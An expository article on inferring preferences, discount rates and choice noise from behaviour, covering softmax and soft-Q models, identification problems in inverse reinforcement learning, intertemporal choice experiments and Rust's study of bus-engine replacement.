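# Inferring Utility and Discounting from the Choices of Biased or Noisy Agents

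## The problem and the tools needed to state it

Inferring utility from choices means working out what an agent values from what it does. Economists have done this for decades with shoppers, workers and savers. Since 2000, computer scientists have done it with car drivers, helicopter pilots and others, under the name inverse reinforcement learning. The task is much harder because people don't always do what serves them best. They slip, act on false beliefs and misjudge what they will later want or do, so an observer who wants to know what they value must also form a view of how they go wrong.

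A smoker who says they want to quit may keep smoking for several reasons. They may enjoy cigarettes more than they admit. They may discount the future so steeply that illness in thirty years hardly matters to them. They may intend every month to quit the next month, without foreseeing that next month will feel the same. Or they may be nearly indifferent each time they decide, so that a run of cigarettes reflects little more than chance. These explanations can all fit the same record of purchases, but they call for different advice. An adviser can tell a smoker who strongly enjoys cigarettes about the risks and then leave them alone. A smoker who keeps misjudging next month might want a way to commit to quitting, such as a deposit they forfeit if they relapse.

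*Is Addiction "Rational"?* (Gruber and Koszegi, 2000) starts from the "rational addiction" model, in which smokers weigh future harm consistently, and instead gives smokers time-inconsistent preferences, so that their later preferences overturn their earlier plans. Both models predict that smokers look ahead. Gruber and Koszegi found that they do, using monthly cigarette consumption after states had enacted a tax increase but before it took effect. This finding therefore does not show which model is right, but the choice matters for tax policy. The best tax is at least one dollar a pack higher in the inconsistent model, because the government should then also count the harm that smokers do to themselves. In the published version of the paper, the case for inconsistency rests on evidence that smokers underestimate how hard it is to quit and look for self-control devices.

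Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use a similar example of a smoker in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* to make the general point that a model may predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what the person values.

### States, actions and values

A problem in which choices have later consequences is usually written as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, and transition probabilities T(s′|s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

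In a toy example, a smoker is either hooked or free each week. A hooked smoker can either smoke as usual and stay hooked, or try to quit. An attempt succeeds with probability one half, and the smoker is then free for good. If it fails, they start the next week hooked.

A utility function U(s, a), which computer scientists call a reward function, assigns each state and action a number for how much the agent values that combination at that moment. Suppose a week of smoking is worth 1, a week of trying to quit is worth −2 (withdrawal is unpleasant) and a week free of the addiction is worth 2. A policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. For example, a hooked agent might smoke with probability 0.73 and try to quit with probability 0.27. Watching an agent can reveal at most its policy, so its utility has to be inferred.

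The smoker's immediate utilities favour smoking every time, so the reason to try must come from later weeks. The value Q(s, a) of an action adds the two together:

Q(s, a) = U(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′|s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over possible next states, the maximum is over the actions available in each, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on utility one week away. If γ = 0.9, freedom is worth 2 + 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 + … = 20. Trying is worth 12.73, slightly more than the 12.45 from smoking this week and trying from next week on. If γ = 0.8, freedom is worth only 10, and smoking is worth 5 while trying is worth 4. Reducing patience without changing tastes has changed the best policy from trying every week to never trying.

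### Discounting and the preference reversal

A discount function d(t) gives the weight on utility that arrives after a delay t. The exponential form, d(t) = γ^t, reduces this weight by the same proportion with each additional unit of delay. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) trace the exponential form's dominance in economics to a 1937 article by Paul Samuelson. Samuelson himself thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of utilities discounted this way.

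Under exponential discounting, delaying two rewards by the same amount never changes which one a person prefers. Suppose someone chooses between $100 after t days and $110 after t + 1 days, with utility measured in dollars. The discounted values are 100 × γ^t and 110 × γ^(t+1). The factor γ^t cancels, so the choice depends only on whether 1.1 × γ exceeds 1. Someone who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow must therefore also prefer $100 in 30 days to $110 in 31 days.

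Many people instead take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. Hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), produces this pattern. With k = 0.2 per day, $110 tomorrow has a present value of 110/1.2, or $91.67, which is less than $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth 100/7, or $14.29, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/7.2, or $15.28, so the person prefers the larger sum. They are indifferent when the smaller payment is five days away and prefer the smaller payment when it is closer than that. Any k above 0.1 gives the same reversal. Economists often use a simpler quasi-hyperbolic form, which does not discount immediate utility and multiplies all future utility by γ^t and by a further factor β below 1. This extra weight on the immediate moment is called present bias.

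The evidence for declining discount rates is strong, though less clean than textbooks suggest. Frederick and colleagues report a study by Richard Thaler in which the median respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years in place of $15 now, which implies yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. But when Frederick and colleagues dropped studies with horizons of a year or less, the decline across studies vanished. Daniel Read offered another explanation for such data. He suggested that people may discount more in total when an interval is divided into smaller pieces, which would also produce higher measured rates over short delays. Most experiments also don't test whether people change their minds as time passes, which the theory of self-control assumes, because subjects usually state both preferences in one sitting. Their answers imply that the same person, asked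 again after thirty days, would switch to the smaller, earlier reward only if the discount function stays the same over time.

A discount function also does not fully determine how an agent plans. An agent whose preferences will shift may foresee the shift (a sophisticated agent) or not (a naive agent), and the two can act quite differently in the same situation.

### Choices that look random

Real choices do not follow values perfectly. The most common way to allow for this is softmax choice, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

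π(a|s) = exp(α × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α × Q(s, b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b open to the agent. The noise parameter α controls how closely choices follow values. At α = 0 the agent picks at random, and as α grows it comes closer to always picking the best action. For the smoker with γ = 0.9, the value of trying is 0.27 higher than the value of smoking. This smoker smokes in 43 percent of hooked weeks at α = 1 and in 6 percent at α = 10. The choice probabilities depend only on the product of α and the value gap, so α has no meaning apart from the scale of utility.

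One interpretation of the randomness is that it represents error. The agent knows the value of each option but sometimes fails to choose the best one, and mistakes that lose more value are rarer. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, follow common usage in calling this agent Boltzmann-rational.

The other reading is that the agent makes no errors. Econometricians came to this view because an optimal policy in a Markov decision process normally picks one action in each state, so two people in the same recorded state should do the same thing, but in real data they do not. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the remedy is to assume the agent sees something the observer cannot. Each action has an extra payoff ε(a), which might come from a mood or a chance invitation.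 The agent always picks the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a), and its choices look random only because the observer cannot see ε(a).

The softmax formula follows if the extras are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities. Ignoring a constant that centres the draws on zero, the chance that Q(s, a) + ε(a) lies below some number x is exp(−exp(−α(x − Q(s, a)))). The chance that every action's total lies below x is the product of these terms, which has the same form, centred on (1/α) × log Σ exp(α × Q(s, a)). So the highest total also has a Gumbel distribution, with a known average, and a short integral gives the probability that a particular action has the highest total. Kang (2026) works through the steps in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*.

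The two readings differ over that average. An agent who responds to hidden factors today will respond to new ones tomorrow, and should plan for them. The value of tomorrow's state is then the log-sum expression above, not the largest Q. The result is called soft Q, and the version that uses the maximum is called hard Q. The soft value of a state always lies between the maximum and the maximum plus (log n)/α, where n is the number of actions, so the gap shrinks toward zero as α grows.

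The gap between hard and soft Q can be large at moderate α. Suppose a diner books today for tomorrow, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. One restaurant serves a single dish worth 1, and the other serves ten dishes worth 0.9 each. Under hard Q, the single dish is slightly better, and the diner books it 52 percent of the time. Under soft Q, the menu of ten is worth 0.9 + log 10, or about 3.2, and the diner books that restaurant 88 percent of the time. This makes sense for someone whose moods change, since one of the ten dishes will probably suit tomorrow's mood, but not for someone who merely makes mistakes when choosing. An observer who applied hard Q to the moody diner, knowing the single dish to be worth 1, would conclude that each of the ten dishes was worth 3.2. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), draws the same contrast in general terms, noting that soft-Q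 policies, unlike Boltzmann-rational ones, may take suboptimal actions with high probability.

Another possibility is the model of Evans and colleagues, in which the agent chooses by softmax, expects to keep doing so and to make mistakes, and therefore averages over its own future choices. If tomorrow offers options worth 1 and 0, with α = 1, then tomorrow's value is 1 under hard Q, 1.31 under soft Q and 0.73 for this agent.

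Machine learning researchers mostly derive soft Q differently, by giving the agent a bonus for keeping its policy spread out over several actions (an entropy bonus). Kang proves that the entropy bonus and the hidden Gumbel extras lead to the same values and the same policy, so no one can distinguish them using only records of states and actions. Rawat and Rust see little reason why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy. Skalse and Abate are more sympathetic, because a traveller who often makes mistakes might well prefer a slower direct train to a faster route with tight connections, and the entropy bonus roughly captures that caution.

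### Inference as inversion

A decision model is the whole rule that turns a utility function into a policy: the discount function, the noise, the agent's beliefs and any biases. Run forwards, it predicts behaviour. Inference runs it backwards, usually with Bayes' rule:

P(U, d, α | choices) ∝ P(choices | U, d, α) × P(U, d, α)

The last term is the prior, the plausibility of each combination of utility, discounting and noise before the observer sees any choices. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that combination would make the observed choices. For a series of choices, the likelihood is the product of the policy's probabilities for each choice.

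Three versions of the toy smoker illustrate this. All have α = 1 and hard Q, and all assign the same utilities to trying and to freedom.

| Smoker | γ | Utility of smoking | Q(smoke) | Q(try) | Chance of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, mild taste | 0.9 | 1 | 12.45 | 12.73 | 43% |
| Impatient, mild taste | 0.8 | 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 73% |
| Patient, strong taste | 0.9 | 1.45 | 14.55 | 13.55 | 73% |

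Suppose the observer knows that the taste is mild, thinks patience and impatience equally likely, and sees four hooked weeks: three of smoking and one failed attempt to quit. The impatient smoker produces that sequence with probability 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27, about 0.105, and the patient one with probability 0.046. The observer should therefore put the chance of impatience at 70 percent.

Realistic versions of the problem have far more unknowns. Evans and colleagues infer utility, beliefs, the discount rate k, the noise α and the agent's type (consistent, naive or sophisticated) together, starting from a flat prior over a bounded range for each. This breadth is necessary because the same choice can have many explanations. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. This person may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may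 want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. Steinhardt and Evans are interested in the problem because of AI safety, where Stuart Russell and others have proposed this kind of inference as a way for machines to learn human values.

### How two fields reached the same mathematics

Economists have long treated choices as evidence of preferences, an approach called revealed preference. In 1973 Daniel McFadden gave the idea a statistical form for one-off choices, using hidden extras and the softmax formula. By the mid-1980s economists were also estimating models of sequences of choices, a field they call dynamic discrete choice, and in 1987 John Rust extended McFadden's hidden extras and softmax formula to it. In machine learning, the problem arose because engineers could train a robot once they had a reward function, but nobody knew how to write one down for a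 task like scrambling an egg. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed recovering the reward function from demonstrations, and described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir added Bayesian inference in 2007, with softmax choice over hard Q. In 2010 Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived a softmax policy over soft Q from the principle of maximum entropy. Rawat and Rust show in their survey of the two fields that this is nearly the same model Rust had derived from hidden extras more than twenty years before.

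Economists and computer scientists still infer preferences for different purposes. Economists mostly want to predict behaviour under untried policies. One group estimated Danish households' preferences over cars under very high purchase taxes, then used them to predict the effects of lower car taxes and more expensive petrol. Computer scientists mostly want an agent that acts well. A team at Google, for example, inferred a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved its route quality by 16 to 24 percent. A utility function that merely reproduces good choices can be enough for a recommender that stays on the same roads, but not for forecasting what people will do under a new tax.

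### Too little data, or no answer in the data

An observer can be unsure for two different reasons. One is too little data, as is the case after four weeks of watching. With records from a thousand identical smokers, the observer could tell whether the chance of smoking is 43 or 73 percent, and so distinguish the patient smoker with a mild taste from the impatient one.

The impatient smoker with a mild taste and the patient one with a strong taste both smoke in 73 percent of hooked weeks, so no number of records would separate them. Each new observation multiplies the two likelihoods by the same number, which leaves the odds between these explanations at their prior value. A quantity is identified if unlimited data would fix it uniquely under the assumed decision model, and partially identified if unlimited data would only narrow it to a set. The pair of taste and patience is only partially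 identified here.

The toy smoker's policy contains a single free number, the chance of smoking when hooked, which cannot determine all five unknowns: three utilities, a discount factor and a noise parameter. More states and actions add numbers to the policy, but they also add unknowns. As Rawat and Rust point out, the log of the ratio between two choice probabilities gives only the difference between two Q-values (scaled by α), not their levels. Even if γ is known, other utility functions can produce the same policy, because potential shaping moves value between moments without changing what the agent does. If the decision model is also unknown, behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes.

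Researchers get around this problem by making assumptions that yield a unique answer. They often treat the discount factor as known or fix the utility of one action. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the example of an outside option with an immediate utility of zero. With the other quantities fixed as in the table, an observer who sets γ to 0.9 will infer that smoking is worth 1.45, while one who sets it to 0.8 will infer that it is worth 1. Both answers fit the data perfectly, so an observer who assumed the wrong γ could not tell from the fit.

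Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard decision models, this kind of ambiguity causes no problems when the inferred utility is used in the environment it came from, but that this guarantee does not extend to a new environment. Suppose a clinic makes a one-off offer to the two smokers who each have a 73 percent chance of smoking. If they try to quit this week, they will receive a payment in ten weeks that is worth 5 units of utility when it arrives. The impatient smoker values the payment today at 5 × 0.8^10, or 0.54, and still smokes with probability 61 percent. The patient smoker values it at 1.74 and smokes with probability 32 percent. An observer who had seen only ordinary weeks could not have predicted which response the offer would get, but could learn a good deal about how much a smoker discounts by making the offer and watching the response.

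## A smaller reward now or a larger one later: how noise and discounting trade off

Offering people delayed payments and watching what they choose is the standard way to measure discounting. In the simplest version, an experimenter offers someone 10 now or 20 later, repeats the offer many times, and counts how often the person waits. Suppose for now that utility is linear in money, so that 20 is worth exactly twice as much as 10, and let D be the discount weight on the later reward. (D could be γ^t or 1/(1 + kt). A single delay cannot distinguish them.) Under softmax choice, the log odds of waiting, meaning the logarithm of the chance of waiting divided by the chance of not waiting, are:

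log odds of waiting = α × (20D − 10)

If the person waits 73 percent of the time, the log odds are 1. That gives the experimenter one equation with two unknowns. Each row of this table solves it:

| α | D | Waits for 20 (log odds) | Waits for 30 (log odds) | Utility of 30 at which they would wait for it 92% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 73% (1) | 98% (4) | 25 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 73% (1) | 92% (2.5) | 30 |
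| 0.125 | 0.9 | 73% (1) | 89% (2.125) | 33.3 |

Someone who discounts the later reward by 40 percent and chooses fairly consistently waits exactly as often as someone who discounts it by 10 percent and chooses much more erratically. An experimenter who assumed α = 0.5 would conclude that D is 0.6, even if the person was the patient, erratic one. The experimenter can infer D without knowing α only if the waiting rate is exactly one half, because the log odds are then zero and 20D must equal 10.

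A second question can help. If the experimenter offers 30 later against the same 10 now, the three people in the table wait at different rates. If L1 and L2 are the log odds of waiting in the two questions, then L2 − L1 = 10αD and α = (2 × L2 − 3 × L1)/10. In practice, the two patient people are still hard to tell apart, because they wait 92 and 89 percent of the time, and an observed rate near 90 percent has a standard error of 3 points even after 100 answers.

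The second question works only because linear utility fixed the value of 30 in advance. Suppose the person waits for the 30 in 92 percent of cases, but the experimenter lets 30 have any utility. Then the first row fits both answers if 30 is worth 25 to this person, and the last row fits them if it is worth 33.3. Offering 40 or 50 later against the same 10 doesn't help, because each new amount adds one equation but also one unknown, its utility.

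Part of this ambiguity remains no matter which questions we ask, because choices reveal only the product of α and the scale of utility. A millionaire's answers may look more random than a student's because 10 dollars matters less to a millionaire. D does not have this problem because it depends only on relative utilities, so the scale cancels.

Choices between two future rewards also can't separate present bias from α. The quasi-hyperbolic factor β multiplies the values of both rewards, so the log odds depend on α and β only through their product. Someone with β = 0.5 and α = 0.4 therefore chooses with the same probabilities as someone with no present bias and α = 0.2.

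### Why very impatient people can seem patient

In the questions so far, more patient people always wait more often, because the 10 is available at once and patience raises only the value of the later reward. This isn't always true when both rewards are delayed. For a choice between 10 after one period and 20 after two, with exponential discounting and α = 1, the log odds of waiting are 20γ² − 10γ.

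At γ = 0.5 the two rewards have the same value, and the person waits half the time. The rate falls to 31 percent at γ = 0.4 and 22 percent at γ = 0.25, then rises to 31 percent at γ = 0.1 and 48 percent at γ = 0.01. It rises again because softmax choice depends on the gap between two values, not their ratio. The sooner and later rewards are worth 4 and 3.2 at γ = 0.4, and 1 and 0.2 at γ = 0.1. The gap is 0.8 in both cases, even though the less patient person values the sooner reward five times as highly as the later one. Someone who hardly cares about the future places little value on either future reward, so they choose between them almost at random.

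So an experimenter who sees a waiting rate of 31 percent can't tell whether γ is 0.1 or 0.4, even if they know α. If the rate is 10 percent, no value of γ fits at α = 1, and γ = 0.25 comes closest.

*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015; published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2018) shows that the problem affects any model that adds independent, identically distributed random shocks to the values of the options, as softmax does. In such a model the chance of waiting rises and falls with the value gap (later minus sooner), so it declines steadily with impatience only if the gap does. When both rewards lie in the future, an agent who gives the future no weight values both at zero, so the gap is zero. Moderately impatient agents prefer the sooner reward, so for them the gap is negative. As impatience increases, the gap therefore falls below zero and then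 rises back to zero, and the chance of waiting follows it. The result holds for exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with any continuous utility function that increases with money, and for every pair of future rewards that patient and impatient agents rank differently. The problem does not arise when one reward is immediate and the other delayed, because the value of the immediate reward does not depend on patience.

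For exponential discounting, their formula for the turning point amounts to

γ = (t1 × u1 / (t2 × u2))^(1/(t2 − t1))

where u1 and u2 are the utilities of the sooner and later rewards, and t1 and t2 are their delays. In the example this is 10/40, or 0.25.

In most experiments, the turning point is too high to matter. In a field experiment by Andersen and colleagues (2008), 253 Danish adults chose between 3,000 kroner in one month and larger sums after delays of up to 25 months. Apesteguia and Ballester calculate that the question with the lowest turning point offered 3,313 kroner in 25 months, and that the chance of waiting would start to rise only at a discount rate of 425 percent a year. Longer delays lower the turning point. If the first payment came after five years, with the same two-year gap, it would be 24 percent a year, and typical estimates for the population are about 25 percent.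 Studies that ask people about retirement income could therefore be affected.

### Noise in patience instead of noise in value

Apesteguia and Ballester's remedy is a random-parameter model, in which a person's patience varies from one choice to the next and the person picks whichever option is better at their current level of patience. In the example, they wait whenever their momentary γ is above 0.5. This happens less often for people whose typical γ is lower, so the chance of waiting always falls as impatience rises. Suppose the momentary discount rate, 1/γ − 1, follows a log-logistic distribution with shape parameter 2. Someone whose median γ is 0.4 then waits 31 percent of the time, as before, but someone whose median γ is 0.1 waits only 1 percent of the time.

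For the Danish delay questions, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated similar yearly discount rates with softmax noise (27 percent) and random patience (26 percent). The choice of noise model mattered more for the lotteries that Andersen and colleagues gave the same people. The estimated coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of extra money declines, was 0.66 with softmax noise and 0.75 with the random-parameter model. Among the most risk-averse fifth of participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

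The remedy has trouble with options that are worse at every level of patience, such as 10 later against 20 now. A random-parameter model assigns these options zero probability, yet people sometimes choose them. Apesteguia and Ballester therefore suggest adding a small probability that the person slips and takes the opposite of what they intended. When they added such slips to both models of the Danish delay choices, the best-fitting slip rate with exponential discounting was 6 percent under random patience and 23 percent under softmax, which suggests that softmax noise alone describes these choices rather badly.

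In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, which is about risk, Keffert and Schweizer (2024) doubt that the pattern is always a fault. An extremely cautious person judges a lottery almost entirely by its worst outcome, and so is nearly indifferent between two lotteries with the same worst outcome, while a moderately cautious person clearly prefers the safer one. In their view, the problem is that this pair of lotteries is a poor test of caution, not that the choice model is wrong. The same reasoning applies to 10 after one period and 20 after two. Someone with γ = 0.01 has almost nothing at stake, so it is plausible that they choose nearly at random. A random-parameter model excludes this because its predictions depend only on which option is better, not on how much better it is.

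The two models also differ in what counts as a mistake. Keffert and Schweizer point out that random utility models already divide behaviour into preferences and errors, which is useful to a policymaker who wants to serve people's preferences and ignore their errors. With random patience, every choice except for slips is right for the person's patience at that moment, so an adviser would have to decide which of the person's many momentary discount rates, if any, to act on.

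Much of the practical problem goes away if the researcher estimates the noise parameter separately for each person. When Keffert and Schweizer fitted a standard random utility model to the Danish lottery choices with one noise level for everybody, the estimates of risk aversion fell in a narrow range. With a separate noise level for each person, the estimates mostly agreed with those from other models, including the random-parameter one. In *REDRUM*, Conte and Hey (2026) likewise conclude that the distortion in lottery experiments occurs only under restrictive assumptions about the noise. For delayed rewards, an extra question can have the same effect. If the experimenter also offers 10 now against 20 after one period, still with α = 1, the person with γ = 0.4 waits 12 percent of the time and the person with γ = 0.1 almost never does.

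### Curved utility looks like impatience

Assuming linear utility allowed a second question to separate noise from discounting, but that assumption is doubtful for large sums. If each extra krone is worth less than the one before, a person may turn down a larger, later sum because the extra money adds little, rather than because they mind waiting. An experimenter who assumes linear utility will attribute this choice to impatience.

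Suppose someone is indifferent between 3,000 kroner in a month and 3,750 kroner a year after that. With linear utility, the weight on the extra year is 3,000/3,750, or 0.8, so the discount rate is 25 percent. If utility is instead x^(1−r), where r is the coefficient of risk aversion, the weight becomes 0.8^(1−r). The discount rate is then 7.9 percent with r = 0.66, the softmax estimate from the Danish lotteries, and 5.7 percent with r = 0.75, the random-parameter estimate. Where the noise is placed hardly mattered for the delay questions alone, but here it changes the discount rate by more than a quarter.

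These figures are calculated as if the payment were the person's only income. If people mentally add it to what they would have spent anyway, utility is closer to linear over such small sums and the correction is smaller. But the correction lowers the estimated discount rate whenever utility is concave. Andersen and colleagues gave lotteries and delayed payments to the same people to estimate risk and time preferences together.

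Lotteries may not measure the curvature that applies to choices between dates. Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023), in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, cite evidence that utility is closer to linear in money when people choose between dates than when they choose between risks. If so, an experimenter who estimates r from lotteries will overcorrect for curvature and make people look more patient than they are.

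### How well experiments recover k and α

Even if the model is right and utility is linear, an experiment may ask too few questions or the wrong ones. Researchers check for this with parameter-recovery studies. They pick values of k and α, simulate the answers of people with those values, estimate k and α from the simulated answers, and compare the estimates with the original values.

Ballard and colleagues did this for 11 models of delayed choice, using three existing sets of questions. For each model and set, they drew 100 combinations of parameter values from fits to real participants and simulated the experiment 100 times with each combination. The correlations below are between the true and estimated values of both the discount rate and the noise parameter in the exponential and hyperbolic models.

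| Questions | What they offer | Correlation of true and estimated values |
|---|---|---|
| 27, the Kirby questionnaire | 11 to 80 now, or 25 to 85 in 7 to 186 days | 0.33 to 0.51 |
| 380, a full grid | 100 now, or 120 to 500 in 2 to 38 months | 0.85 to 0.98 |
| 300, different for each participant | Two delayed rewards, chosen to bring out particular effects | Poor |

The result for the Kirby questionnaire is troubling because it is one of the most common measures of discounting, and researchers often use it to study addiction. Ballard and colleagues think that 27 questions provide too little information. The third set fails for a different reason. In two of its three parts, most participants chose the same option at least 85 percent of the time, and a wide range of combinations of k and α fit such one-sided answers about equally well.

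A more recent study seems to contradict this. Kvam, Sokratous and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing likelihood-based and likelihood-free approaches to fitting and comparing models*, simulated 100,000 people answering the same 27 questions. They recovered both k and α accurately, except for people with discount rates so extreme that they always waited or never did. Three estimation methods, one of them a neural network, gave almost the same results, so a better algorithm probably doesn't explain why these results differ from those of Ballard and colleagues.

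A more likely explanation is that the people Kvam and colleagues simulated differed more from each other. Their values for the logarithm of k came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. A reward loses half its value in about eight years for someone one standard deviation below the mean, and in about a week for someone one standard deviation above it. Ballard and colleagues drew their values from fits to actual participants, who probably vary much less. If estimates of log k have an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, their correlation with the true values is 0.95 when the true values have a standard deviation of 3, but only 0.45 when they have a standard deviation of 0.5. The questionnaire may therefore separate extreme cases well enough but be a poor guide to differences within an ordinary group.

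Real people's true parameter values are unknown, but researchers can test the same people repeatedly. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* reports excellent stability for both parameters, with intraclass correlations (where 1 means perfect agreement) of 0.93 for k and 0.91 for α. This suggests that chance error is small, but there could still be systematic error, since a researcher who wrongly assumes linear utility will make much the same mistake in every session. With practice, participants also chose more consistently and discounted less, so α partly reflects familiarity with the task.

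All these simulations estimate k and α with the same discount function that produced the answers. Identifying the right function is harder still. Kvam and colleagues trained a neural network to tell from the 27 answers which of three models had produced them. It was right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 37 to 51 percent for standard statistical criteria and 33 percent for guessing. *Theory as data compression* (2026) simulated noisy measurements of the discount weights themselves and found that common criteria became less reliable as the noise increased. A criterion based on minimum description length, which favours the model that allows the shortest summary of the data, identified hyperbolic discounting almost perfectly. But it also tended to choose hyperbolic discounting when the true function was a more complex curve of similar shape.

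The model that fits best may be the wrong one for measurement. People tend to be more patient about larger sums, and the hyperbolic model can fit this pattern only by giving the same person a different k for each amount. A model that subtracts a penalty for waiting from the utility of the reward fits the pattern well, and it came first or second in all three of Ballard and colleagues' comparisons of fit. But even with 380 questions, the correlation between true and estimated values was below 0.1 for at least one of its parameters. Ballard and colleagues recommend the exponential or hyperbolic model for measurement, with questions like those in the grid, provided that the size of the sums doesn't much affect people's patience.

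### Which questions separate the parameters best

A question measures k best when the person finds the two rewards almost equally attractive and the delay is about 1/k. In the hyperbolic model, a delayed reward's value depends on the product of k and the delay. If the product is near zero, the person barely discounts the reward, and if it is very large, the reward has almost no value left. A given percentage change in k changes the reward's value most when the product is 1, at the delay that halves the value. For someone with k = 0.014 per day, that delay is about 70 days. At 7 or 700 days, the same precision would require about nine times as many answers, even if the immediate reward were adjusted to make the choice close.

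A question at exact indifference, however, gives no information about α, because the person chooses each option half the time at every noise level. To measure both parameters, an experimenter needs questions on both sides of indifference. Suppose £100 in 70 days is worth £50 today to someone whose α is 0.1 per pound. Under standard design theory for logistic curves, the pair of immediate offers that most reduces the joint uncertainty about the two parameters is about £35 and £65. This person would wait about 82 percent of the time when offered £35 and 18 percent when offered £65.

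But choosing these amounts requires already knowing roughly what k and α are. Adaptive methods deal with this by using each answer to select the next question. *Step-DAD* (2025) does so for choices between some amount today and £100 after some number of days, starting from a broad prior with a median k of 0.014 per day. *TestBED* (2026), an open-source toolkit for adaptive experiments, initially centres the delays on 1/k for a typical person, the delay that halves the reward's value. Ballard and colleagues did not test adaptive methods, but they expect them to yield more reliable estimates. The tailored questions that did so badly in their study were designed to bring out known effects, not to measure k and α. For any fixed set of questions, they advise researchers to run a recovery simulation before relying on the estimates.

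None of this solves the problem of unknown utility. For that, the same amounts have to appear both as immediate and as later rewards. Consider four questions with the same delay:

- 20 later or 10 now
- 30 later or 10 now
- 40 later or 20 now
- 40 later or 30 now

The later reward rises from 20 to 30 between the first and second questions, which increases the log odds of waiting by αD times the extra utility of 30 over 20. The immediate reward rises from 20 to 30 between the third and fourth, which reduces the log odds by α times the same extra utility. Dividing the increase by the reduction gives D, whatever the amounts are worth to the person. For someone with linear utility, α = 0.2 and D = 0.75, the changes are 1.5 and 2, and their ratio is 0.75. The method assumes that the person's utility function and noise level stay the same across all four questions. If the experimenter repeats the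 questions with a delay one period longer, dividing the new discount weight by the original one gives γ in the quasi-hyperbolic model, and β then follows from either weight.

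## When to replace a machine: choices that fit every discount factor

The experimenters in the previous section chose which rewards and delays to offer. Most observers can only watch someone face the same decision month after month, with each choice affecting the later ones. The best-known study of this kind is about the man who decided when to replace the engines of city buses in Madison, Wisconsin.

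Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used the records of Harold Zurcher, the bus company's superintendent of maintenance, to infer how costly Zurcher thought it was to run an ageing engine. The records cover 162 buses between December 1974 and May 1985, with a monthly odometer reading and a repair diary for each. The engines Zurcher replaced had lasted a little over 200,000 miles on average, but some lasted only 82,000 and others 387,000. Rust analysed the 104 newest buses, which gave 8,156 monthly decisions.

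Each month, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it. If he kept it, the company paid for running the bus, including the passenger goodwill it lost when the bus broke down. If he replaced it, the company paid for a rebuilt engine and the mileage count returned to zero. With x for the mileage since the last replacement, the utilities are:

U(x, keep) = −c(x)

U(x, replace) = −R − c(0)

The monthly running cost at mileage x is c(x), and the cost of replacement is R. Rust set c(0) to zero because adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change any choice. The hidden extras in this model include a driver's report that the engine is running well or a free bay in the workshop. Zurcher therefore chooses by softmax over soft Q, and we can set α to 1.

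Rust first tried to estimate the monthly discount factor γ along with the costs, but could not determine its value. A higher R and a lower γ both make Zurcher postpone replacements, the latter because a new engine saves money mostly in later months. A cost one year away keeps 99.9 percent of its weight at γ = 0.9999 and only 78 percent at γ = 0.98, yet the two values fitted the records almost equally well. When Rust let γ vary, the estimate tended to move towards 1, possibly because Zurcher was minimising the long-run average cost without discounting. Rust eventually fixed γ in advance and compared two extreme values, 0.9999 and 0, where a value of 0 describes a manager who considers only the current month.

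### How well each discount factor fits

If running costs rise linearly with mileage, the patient model fits better. It makes Zurcher's actual decisions about 600 times as probable as the myopic model does, and if he had been myopic, a gap this large would appear in only about one sample in 3,000. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?*, resolved some discrepancies in the mileage data, repeated the tests and got essentially the same p-values.

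But Rust also tried more flexible cost functions. This table gives the log-likelihood of the replacement decisions for some of them (closer to zero is better):

| Running cost c(x) | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −300.3 | −306.6 |
| Quadratic | −297.9 | −299.3 |
| Cubic | −296.5 | −296.4 |
| A separate number for each mileage band | −261.6 | −261.6 |

The patient model's advantage shrinks with the quadratic cost function and disappears with the cubic. In the last row, where each of 90 mileage bands has its own running cost, both models reproduce exactly how often Zurcher replaced engines in each band. His choices are therefore evidence of patience only when combined with the assumption of a simple cost function. Rust acknowledges this in a footnote, where he calls the discount factor "nonparametrically unidentified".

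In the footnote, he also explains why he still rejected γ = 0. A manager who ignores the future will replace an engine only if it is very expensive to run, so the myopic model fits only if running costs climb steeply. For the buses bought in 1975, the patient straight-line model implies that monthly costs rise by about $1.70 for every 5,000 miles. Converting the myopic estimates to dollars in the same way gives about $70. An engine with 300,000 miles on it would then cost about $4,200 a month more to run than a new one, compared with about $100 in the patient model. The larger figure is implausible given what people know about buses, rather than because of anything in Zurcher's choices.

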